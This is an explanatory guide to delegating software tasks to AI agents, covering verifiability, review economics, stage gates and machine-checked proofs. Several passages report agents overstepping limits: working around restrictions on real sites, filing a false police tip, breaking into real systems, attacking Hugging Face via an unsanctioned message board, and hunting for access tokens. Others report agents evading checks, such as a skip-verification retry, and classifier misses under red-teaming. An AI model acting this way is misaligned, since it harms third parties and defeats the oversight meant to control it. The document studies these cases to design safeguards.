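In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction cut some of them by 20%. Forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that four growth curves fit the data up to early 2026 equally well but predict very different futures. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

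The sharpest criticism concerns the tasks themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

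Those ratios don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. Naam's longer figures are conversions from Epoch AI's capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Staff also ask for things that no one could complete as described. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be very short.

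Still, the direction of the gap is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. METR's 80% horizon is therefore probably optimistic for a company's everyday requests.

### Getting the same answer every time

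A time horizon averages over repeated runs, so it can hide how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model got credit only for being right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Some of the errors must therefore occur on some attempts but not others, because a model that always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest would have scored the same either way.

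These are short questions, not software tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which many coding tasks don't involve. But someone who delegates the same small job every night needs the stricter kind of reliability. With a 97% chance of success each night, an agent would get through a 30-day month without a failure only 40% of the time. A single successful trial is weak evidence that an agent can run for a month without failing.

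### Code that has to survive the next change

METR's tasks end when the scorer accepts the result, but real software usually changes again, often within days. Code that passes its current tests can still make the next feature harder to add.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed *SlopCodeBench* to measure this. An agent writes a program to a specification, then repeatedly extends its own code as it receives new requirements. For example, the first version of a code-search tool might handle one programming language, and a later requirement might add several more. The agent chooses the internal design, so it has to build on its early decisions. The benchmark has 20 such problems, divided into 93 stages.

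None of the 11 models in the March 2026 results completed any problem from start to finish. The code also got worse as the agents added to it. In about 80% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in a few tangled functions, and in about 90% the share of redundant or duplicated code grew. Both measures stayed roughly flat over time in the human-written projects studied. Prompts asking for better code improved the first version but did not stop the decline.

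The models from late 2026 are stronger and may do much better. The test's design is still useful because it detects a failure that compounds across tasks. An agent could complete ten separate two-hour changes successfully and still leave a code base in which the eleventh takes twice as long, and under a no-look standard nobody would notice the problem until that eleventh change.

### Choosing a success rate before a task length

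Before looking up a task length, a team should work out how often an agent has to succeed for delegation to be worthwhile. The required success rate depends mainly on what happens to a bad result.

Suppose an engineer would need four hours to do a task herself, ten minutes to brief an agent on it, and 30 minutes to review the result. If her review catches every error and she has to redo failed work from scratch, delegating saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than 17% of the time, because the 40 minutes of briefing and review are 17% of the 240 minutes the task would take her. A mediocre success rate is therefore enough to make delegation worthwhile, ignoring the cost of running the agent.

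If nobody reviews the result and each error takes 40 hours to find and repair, delegation saves time only when the agent succeeds more than about 90% of the time. If each error takes 400 hours, the threshold is about 99%.

For Opus 4.6, the logistic curve through METR's two estimates gives about a 65% chance of success on a four-hour task, and the half-life model gives 79%. Both are far above the 17% the engineer needs if she reviews the result, but below the 90% she needs if she doesn't, so she should delegate the task only if she intends to review it. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Applying that stricter standard would cut 65% to roughly 32%, which is still enough to justify delegating with review.

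If the required rate is 90%, the same two curves give lengths of 14 minutes and 1.8 hours. The team could start with tasks at the short end, record the results and move to longer ones if the agent keeps succeeding. The team needs enough trials to support the rate it has chosen. On a random sample of similar tasks, 14 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 80%. It would take 29 in a row for 90%, and 299 for 99%.

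## Sorting tasks by how well the result can be checked

An engineer who reviews an agent's work can accept a much lower success rate than one who doesn't, as long as the review catches the errors. Whether a review catches them depends on the task. Anyone can see that a web page fails to load, but two experienced engineers can disagree about whether a database design will cause trouble next year.

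### Four questions about a finished result

A task's verifiability is how reliably and cheaply someone can tell whether the result is right. It depends on four questions:

1. Do the people who will use the result agree on what counts as right?
2. Can a machine apply that standard?
3. How long does checking take compared with doing the task?
4. How soon does an error show if the check misses it?

A task can be easy to check in one way and hard in another. A program that calculates interest has an exact standard, but a mistake in how it treats leap years may not show until the next leap year. Delegating a task and reviewing the result saves an engineer time only if the review takes less time than doing the task.

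The answers below are rough, and a team's own code could change any of them.

| Task | Agreed standard? | Can a machine apply it? | Checking compared with doing | When a missed error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate an existing program in another language | Yes, the original's behavior | Yes, by comparing outputs | Minutes against weeks | When someone uses an untested feature |
| Fix the login tests | Yes | Only for the cases the tests cover | Seconds for the tests, minutes for a reader | When the wrong person gets in |
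| Build an internal dashboard | Mostly | It can check the totals but not the clarity | Minutes against hours | Within days, as colleagues use it |
| Change payment code | Yes | Mostly, but rare cases are easy to miss | An hour against several | From the next payment to the next audit |
| Choose a database design | Partly | Only for properties such as speed | Hours against a day | Months later, when a new feature doesn't fit |
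| Choose a research direction | No | No | Possibly as long as the research | Months or years later |

### What engineers hand over and what they keep

Anthropic followed its August 2025 survey with interviews of the first 53 engineers and researchers to respond. They generally gave Claude work whose results they could check easily. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", the same criterion as in the third question above.

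Engineers also delegated self-contained parts of a project, throwaway code for debugging or research, and simple tasks in areas they knew little about. Many handed over work they found dull. Survey respondents estimated that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. Engineers often did very short tasks themselves, because explaining the team's code to Claude could take longer than doing the work.

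Some of these criteria are indirectly about checking. An engineer can test a self-contained part on its own, and a weak check is good enough for code she will delete tomorrow. But how dull a task is has no bearing on whether the result is right. For example, moving customer records to a new database is tedious, and a mistake could lose some of the records.

The engineers kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization. Many called this boundary a "moving target" that shifted as models improved. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed up to April 2026, users still made most of the planning decisions and left most decisions about execution to Claude.

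Some users gave Claude work outside their expertise to save time, while others kept to areas where they could verify the output. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have noticed the flaw. Whether a result can be checked therefore depends on who checks it. An engineer who barely knows the version-control program Git can see that an error message has gone away, but may not see that the fix discarded a colleague's changes.

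Delegation can also make later checking harder. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that engineers may lose by relying on it. One engineer occasionally did tasks by hand that Claude could have done, to keep their skills.

The interviews are good evidence of how engineers chose tasks, but weaker evidence that they chose well. Some survey respondents spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work out what it did. Anthropic suggests that those who saved time may have chosen tasks they could verify quickly, but it did not test this. The write-up also doesn't give the number of engineers who named each criterion.

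### Reversibility and subjectivity

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more general scheme for deciding how to delegate a task to a person or an AI. It describes tasks by 11 characteristics, including verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity.

Verifiability here means the relative difficulty and cost of validating a task's outcome. A person can accept a mathematical proof or formally verified code without trusting whoever produced it, because the check is enough. Open-ended research is much harder to validate, so it requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

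Reversibility is how fully someone can undo a task's effects. An email that an agent drafts has no permanent effect until the agent sends it. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible actions such as sending external email, making financial trades and deleting databases.

A task is subjective to the extent that success depends on preference rather than fact. An agent asked for a compelling logo usually needs a person to explain what they want and respond to several drafts. For an objective task, the person and the agent can agree on a pass-or-fail condition in advance.

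A task's result can be easy to verify but hard to undo, or hard to verify but easy to undo. Deleting a database is one of the easiest results to verify and one of the hardest to undo. A logo is hard to judge by any fixed standard, but the client can easily reject it. A team that sorted tasks only by verifiability would delegate the database deletion to an agent and have a person design the logo.

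Tomašev and colleagues also argue that for high-consequence work in critical fields, monitoring an agent closely enough can cost so much that using a person is cheaper, even if the agent's work itself costs far less.

### Do agents do better on checkable work?

Verifiability matters because it determines whether anyone catches an agent's mistakes. Agents also seem to make fewer mistakes on work that a machine can check.

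METR's study of SWE-bench patches offers some of the best evidence, because the patches passed the tests much more often than maintainers approved them. The maintainers often objected to qualities the tests did not measure, such as verbose code.

Comparisons between different tasks show the same pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents recreating complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. The copy can be checked precisely against the original program. METR found agents significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act.

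Some tasks in METR's November 2026 results, published by Kinniment and colleagues, depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A test suite can't determine whether an evaluation is worth running or an argument is sound, so people who know the subject have to judge.

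Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting the bar presumably doesn't mean a design is good enough for METR's staff to want to use, since they found none of the designs useful.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They base this partly on CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents. Kapoor and colleagues call the rejections unambiguous and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

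Those rejections are evidence of a chasm, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so it would help to know how the same reviewers judged human-written papers. Naam offers some evidence that the chasm is growing. The time horizon on OpenAI's internal work at an 80% success rate rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, although those extrapolations are uncertain.

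Verifiability may be only part of the explanation. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer, require more background knowledge and be graded more strictly, and any of these could lower an agent's score. Researchers also have less data on such tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. A cleaner experiment would match tasks for length and background knowledge, and vary only how easily someone could check the result.

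### How automatic grading could cause the gap

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of tests. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

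Suppose a developer wants to score 1,000 attempts at a task. If a test suite takes one minute per attempt, the scoring takes about 17 hours of computer time, and 100 computers can finish it in ten minutes. If the attempts are research plans and an expert needs an hour for each, the scoring takes 25 working weeks. A second expert might score the plans differently, and neither expert would know for months whether a plan would have worked.

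Automatic grading can also miss part of a task. If the tests used in training measure only whether code works, the training does not encourage agents to make it readable. This would fit the maintainers' complaints about code quality. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing what its author intended.

One reason to expect the gap to close is that experts can write down what good work looks like, as Epoch AI did in its rubrics, and a model can then grade thousands of attempts against those requirements. But if the grader overstates success, as the Center for AI Safety's automated graders did on freelance projects, training could reward work that only looks good.

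Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. A model that has learned to find a contradiction in a proof might be better at finding one in a research plan. The improvement in METR's ratings of evaluation designs is consistent with this, although training on similar work could also explain it.

Finally, AI could speed up the search for better training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR, in its study of Anthropic, observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This is indirect support, because research could speed up overall while hard-to-grade work still lagged behind.

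It may be hard to tell when the gap has closed. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a team that wants to delegate design work may have to run its own trials. A much better agent would make fewer design mistakes, but an experienced engineer would still need hours to find the remaining ones.

### When a review costs more than it saves

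Once a result has passed the machine checks, a team has to decide whether a person should also review it. A simple rule compares the cost of the review with the loss it would prevent on average. It uses five quantities:

- V is the cost of the review.
- p is the chance that the agent's work contains an error before any checks.
- m is the share of errors that the machine checks miss.
- r is the share of those missed errors that the reviewer would catch.
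- L is the average loss from an error that reaches use, beyond what it would have cost to fix during the review.

The chance that an error gets past the machine checks is p·m. The chance that a reviewer then catches it is p·m·r, so a review prevents an average loss of p·m·r·L. The team should skip the review when

V > p·m·r·L

Suppose a review costs $50, the agent's work contains an error 10% of the time, the machine checks miss 20% of errors, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. The chance that a review catches an error the machine checks missed, p·m·r, is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, or about one in 63. The break-even loss is $50 ÷ 0.016 = $3,125, so if an error would cost less than that, the review costs more than it saves on average.

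An error in an internal dashboard might waste $500 of colleagues' time. The review would prevent an average loss of $8, so the team should skip the review. If managers will use the dashboard to set a budget, and a wrong total could cost $20,000, the review prevents an average loss of $320 and is worth doing.

Payment code is a clearer case. If an error charges customers twice, and the refunds, support calls and lost business come to $100,000, the $50 review prevents an average loss of $1,600.

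The same values of p, m and r are unlikely to suit both tasks. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them using Gemini 2.5 Pro for security-relevant programming. No one in the coding sessions included security requirements in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. The engineers also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine boilerplate, and more experienced engineers did not reliably do better. The study was small and used an older model, but it suggests that errors may be more likely in payment code than in a dashboard, and that reviewers may not read payment code any more skeptically.

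Bappy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's code for high-risk security scenarios was exploitable. Setting p to 0.4 would lower the break-even loss to about $780.

A poor reviewer has the opposite effect. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands at a permission prompt. If a code reviewer caught errors at that rate, the break-even loss in the original example would rise to about $18,400. Under the rule, a task where an error costs $10,000 would then go unreviewed because the review would catch too few errors to justify its cost, not because the task was safe to delegate.

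With the original values, reviewing a delegated change to the payment code costs $50 and leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $400. Delegating the change is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than $450 minus what a person's own mistakes and reviews would have cost.

A team can estimate p·m by having a careful engineer read a random sample of changes that passed the machine checks. One serious error in 50 changes would give 2%, as in the example, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%, which would put the break-even loss below $600. A sample that small can justify skipping reviews of the dashboard, where an error costs $500, but not of a task where an error costs $3,000.

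The rule relies on averages, so it works for losses a company can absorb many times. Suppose most payment errors cost $3,000, but one in 1,000 exposes customers' card details and costs $50 million. That rare case adds $50,000 to the average loss, and few teams have enough records to estimate a chance that small. If the loss bankrupted the company, it could not make up the money on later tasks.

When the possible loss has no upper limit, the rule always recommends a review, but a review is not enough. With the original values, 0.4% of tasks still end in an error that both the machine checks and the reviewer miss. Over 200 tasks, the chance of at least one such error is about 55%. The company should first make the action reversible or prevent the agent from taking it. For example, an agent could write the command that deletes old customer records, and a person could back up the records and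 then run the command.

### A correct result can hide unsafe conduct

The errors discussed so far are in the result, but an agent can also do something harmful while producing a correct result.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

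In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The incident took two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). A grader who looked only at Claude's final answer could not have known about the tip.

Other incidents in 2026 were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real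 and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A score for breaking into a system can't show whether the system was simulated or belonged to a real company.

OpenAI's agents went further in July, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

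These incidents show why a team should judge an agent's conduct separately from its results. If a side effect leaves no trace in the finished change, r is zero no matter how carefully someone reviews the code. For example, a reviewer could approve a correct payment fix without learning that the agent had tested it by charging a real customer's card. Because the incidents happened in evaluations and internal use, they don't show how often agents cause similar harm in ordinary programming.

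## Building machine checks and stage gates

A review of finished code can't reveal everything an agent did while writing it, and reviewing a large change takes a long time. A team can reduce both problems by dividing the work into stages and ending each with a stage gate, a specified check that must pass before the agent can continue.

Suppose an online shop stores the amount of each order as a decimal number, such as 19.99, along with its currency. Computers store most decimal fractions slightly inexactly, so the shop wants to convert the amounts to whole numbers in each currency's smallest unit, with $19.99 becoming 1999. Programmers call this kind of database change a migration. The database holds two million orders, of which 8,000 are in Japanese yen and 12 in Kuwaiti dinars.

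Multiplying every amount by 100, the obvious method, gives the wrong charge in yen, which have no smaller unit in use, and in Kuwaiti dinars, which divide into 1,000 fils. The shop would charge customers in Japan 100 times the price and customers in Kuwait a tenth of it.

### A database migration from start to finish

Before the agent starts, the team writes down its acceptance criteria. All two million orders must still be there afterward, and the new amounts must match the payment company's records for a sample of orders in every currency. The sample has to cover every currency because a random sample of 1,000 orders would have only a 0.6% chance of including one in dinars. Setting the criteria first keeps the team from settling for whatever the agent produces. The criteria were poor if people want to change them after seeing the result, or if the agent meets them all and customers still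 complain.

The agent then gets a workspace with limited permissions. It works on a copy of the database without customers' names, using an account that cannot reach the live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations on a live production database among the company's own incidents. In another case, an agent got an authentication error and searched through settings files for other access tokens. Telling the agent to stay away from the live database is therefore not enough, and the database has to be set up to block the agent's account. Someone also has to check the access logs, which will show if the agent gets through anyway. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

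The team divides the job into five stages:

1. Write the conversion code and test it on made-up orders.
2. Run it on the full copy of the database.
3. Add the new amounts to the live database, next to the old ones.
4. Switch the shop's code to the new amounts.
5. Delete the old amounts.

Small stages keep the agent from building on an error and make the error's cause easier to find. A stage is too big if people can't tell what went wrong when a check fails, or if reviewers only skim the result. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

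The check after each stage runs on a separate machine, from files the agent cannot edit. Otherwise the agent could pass by weakening a test or bypassing it. In another example from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. A team should be suspicious if a test file changed shortly before a pass, or if a stage went ahead without a recorded pass.

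In the first stage, the agent multiplies amounts by 100 and passes its tests, which use only dollar orders. In the second, the comparison with the payment company's records stops at a yen order. The agent adds an exception for yen, and the next run stops at a dinar order. The agent then looks up the number of decimal places for every currency, and its third attempt passes.

That was its last attempt, because the team allows three per stage before a person takes over. A retry limit stops an agent from wasting money on a task it can't do, and from trying so many variations that a wrong one eventually passes an imperfect check. Claude Code has a similar limit in auto mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if there is no user to ask. If the logs are full of nearly identical attempts, the limit is too loose.

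In the third stage, a deployment program with access to the live database runs the approved code. The shop keeps the old amounts and records both old and new amounts for every new order. If the new amounts are wrong, the team can go back to the old ones without losing recent orders. Restoring last night's backup would erase those orders. Rollback limits how long an error can do harm. A team may not find out that its rollback is broken until it needs it, so it should practice on the copy and confirm that the restored orders match.

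The last two stages need human sign-off. Deleting the old amounts can't be undone once the backups expire. Undoing the switch to the new amounts takes seconds, but by then the shop may have charged real customers, and a refund doesn't fix every problem a wrong charge can cause. The person who signs should see the total for each currency before and after, the largest changes and the result of the rollback test. Approvals that arrive within seconds suggest that nobody is reading. The team can test this gate by occasionally submitting a request with a planted error, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

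### What each machine check catches and misses

The gates are only as good as the checks behind them. Five common kinds would find different errors in the conversion code.

| Check | How it works | An error it would catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Confirms that each value is of the kind the code expects | Text in a field for whole numbers | A whole number that is 100 times too large |
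| Unit test | Runs the code on examples that someone chose | $19.99 becoming 1998 | A wrong refund, if nobody chose a refund |
| Property-based test | Generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them | A refund of −$19.99 becoming −1998 | Wrong yen amounts, if the rule is too weak |
| Mutation testing | Plants faults in the code to see whether the tests notice | A missing test for refunds | A currency rule that nobody wrote |
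| Formal proof | Shows that a stated rule holds for every possible input | Any departure from the rule | A mistake in the rule itself |

The error with $19.99 occurs because standard computer arithmetic gives 1998.9999999999998 for 19.99 × 100, and code that drops the decimals stores 1998. A unit test on that amount finds the mistake. The agent might then add 0.5 before dropping the decimals, which works for purchases but turns a refund of −$19.99 into −1998. Someone choosing examples by hand may not think of refunds, but a property-based test that generates negative amounts will soon include one that fails.

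A natural rule for the property-based test is that converting an amount and then converting it back must give the original. Code with the yen error still satisfies this rule, because an order for ¥1,000 becomes 100,000, and dividing by 100 gives ¥1,000 again.

Mutation testing evaluates the tests themselves. A tool might delete the step that adds 0.5, and if every test still passes, the tests have a gap. This is especially useful when an agent wrote the tests too, because a long list of passing tests can check very little. But the tool can alter only code that exists, so it can't detect a missing rule for yen.

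The comparison with the payment company's records caught the yen error because those records came from outside the project. The check didn't require anyone on the team to know how many decimal places a dinar has.

### What a person must read in a machine-checked proof

Formal proof is the strongest of the five checks, and its most demanding recent examples come from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both included versions written in Lean, a formal language with a checker that verifies every step of a proof.

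The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only polynomially with n, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent needs more than polynomially many. Anthropic proved that it needs at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both expressions eventually exceed any polynomial. Aaronson notes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

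The Lean version of Anthropic's proof has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*), and OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines (凤凰网, 2026, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*). Nobody has to read all of that to trust the proof, but Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to read that statement and the definitions it relies on, and check that it matches what the paper means. As 凤凰网 points out, Lean can't tell whether someone left out a premise or changed a definition.

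A formal statement of the result could easily go wrong. Anthropic's paper covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In fields of characteristic 2, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false, and one restricted to ordinary fractions would be weaker than the paper's claim. The proof needs a different polynomial for characteristic 2, and an expert can check whether the formal statement includes it.

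A machine-checked proof sometimes proves a different statement from the one its paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, reports that around 45% of them include some Lean code. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The same could happen in the migration. An agent could give a valid proof that every new amount is exactly 100 times the old one, but the yen amounts would still be wrong.

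Mathematicians can also check that a proof establishes the intended statement. When Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) compared its five main theorems with a separate challenge file that states what the proof must establish, and all five matched. The challenge file works like acceptance criteria that the agent can't edit, and a person can read it without opening the proof's 175,187 modules.

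Sutherland also ran the proof through checkers written independently of Lean's core program, to guard against bugs in Lean itself. Xena mentions that developers had recently found a bug that affected Lean's ability to reject false proofs (its soundness). Claude Code ran Sutherland's checks, but anyone can repeat them with the same programs and files, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

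The cryptography company Succinct had agents write a formal proof for one of its protocols. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labor went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. For a full protocol, a person may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Even so, people spent only about one to two times as long on the project as on writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. In the *Clawristotle* project, a person also sets the definitions and audits the final statement, while agents write the proof. One of its proofs took 10 days and about $6,300 in model fees, and another took 35 days and about $15,000.

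### A compiler built against existing tests

Few companies have a formal specification of their software, but some programs have tests accumulated over years. A C compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions, is one of the best examples because large test suites already exist and developers can compare a new compiler with GCC, a mature one.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini ran each agent in a loop, so that it started a new task as soon as it finished the last. The agents worked in isolated containers without internet access or permission prompts. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code, which cost just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler can build the Linux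 6.9 kernel for three processor types and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, and the $20,000 cost doesn't include his time. He found that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or Claude solves the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

Compiling the Linux kernel was too big a stage for the 16 agents to divide among themselves. It was effectively one giant test, so they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug.

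The finished compiler still failed to build some projects, and its own assembler and linker, which complete the last steps of building a program, were buggy. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The agents also couldn't fit one part that Linux needs to start on some processors within the 32-kilobyte limit. Their version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that part.

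The compiler therefore wasn't a replacement for GCC, despite its 99% pass rate. Tests for correct behavior don't measure some of its defects, such as slow output. Other defects remained even though Carlini knew about them and tried hard to fix them. A check can reject an agent's bad work, but it can't make the agent more capable.

Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

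### Calculating what gates add

If an agent gets each of five stages right 90% of the time, and one bad stage spoils the result, it succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Gates improve on this by sending bad work back. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right and c the share of wrong attempts that the gate catches. If the agent can retry until it passes, the chance that it leaves the stage with correct work is

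s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

When s and c are both 90%, each stage ends correctly 98.9% of the time (0.9 ÷ 0.91), and all five stages do 95% of the time. If the gates catch only half of the errors, those figures fall to 94.7% and 76%.

| Gates | All five stages right | Run stops for a person | Error passes every gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Catch 90%, no retries | 59% | 38% | 3% |
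| Catch 90%, two retries per stage | 94% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Catch 90%, unlimited retries | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Catch 50%, unlimited retries | 76% | 0% | 24% |

Even without retries, gates reduce the share of runs that end in an escaped error from 41% to 3%, because most failures stop the run where a person can see them. Retries turn most of those stops into successes, and two retries per stage work almost as well as an unlimited number.

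These figures assume that retries are independent and that the gates never reject correct work. Rejecting correct work mainly slows the work down. If the gates also rejected 10% of correct work, success with unlimited retries would still be 94%, and the average number of attempts per stage would rise from 1.10 to 1.22.

The assumption about retries matters more. Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated runs on METR's tasks and found that most models either always passed a given task or always failed it. Suppose the agent can't complete 10% of stages, and each attempt at one of them produces a different wrong answer with a 10% chance of passing the gate. With unlimited retries, a wrong answer eventually passes, so 41% of runs end in an escaped error. With a limit of two retries, 9% do, and another 32% stop for a person. The limit doesn't change the agent's 59% success rate, so it is worth having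 even when retries are cheap.

### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

A gate can also fail because it rests on the same mistaken assumption as the work. In the migration, an agent that writes code as if every currency had 100 subunits will write tests that do the same. Suppose the gate misses half of an agent's errors because the checker shares the assumptions behind them, and catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 45% of all errors, and success over five stages falls from 95% to 74%. If the checker shares all of the agent's mistaken assumptions, success falls back to 59%, even though the work passes every gate.

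The risk is greatest when a model reviews a copy of itself. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its paper that copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Lean checks a proof's steps no matter who wrote them, but a model comparing the Lean and printed versions could misread both in the same way.

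In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews an agent's actions sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations. This removes one source of shared error, because the explanations can't mislead the classifier. In Anthropic's first published tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite a project's history.

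A team that tests its gates by planting simple faults, such as a wrong constant, can overlook errors that come from shared assumptions and measure a catch rate of 90% when the true rate is 45%. Mistakes that agents made on earlier projects and cases written by outsiders are better tests. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode, strengthened its classifier, and then let Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

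### Approving every action or interrupting when necessary

A team also has to decide whether people will approve each of the agent's actions or let it run and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

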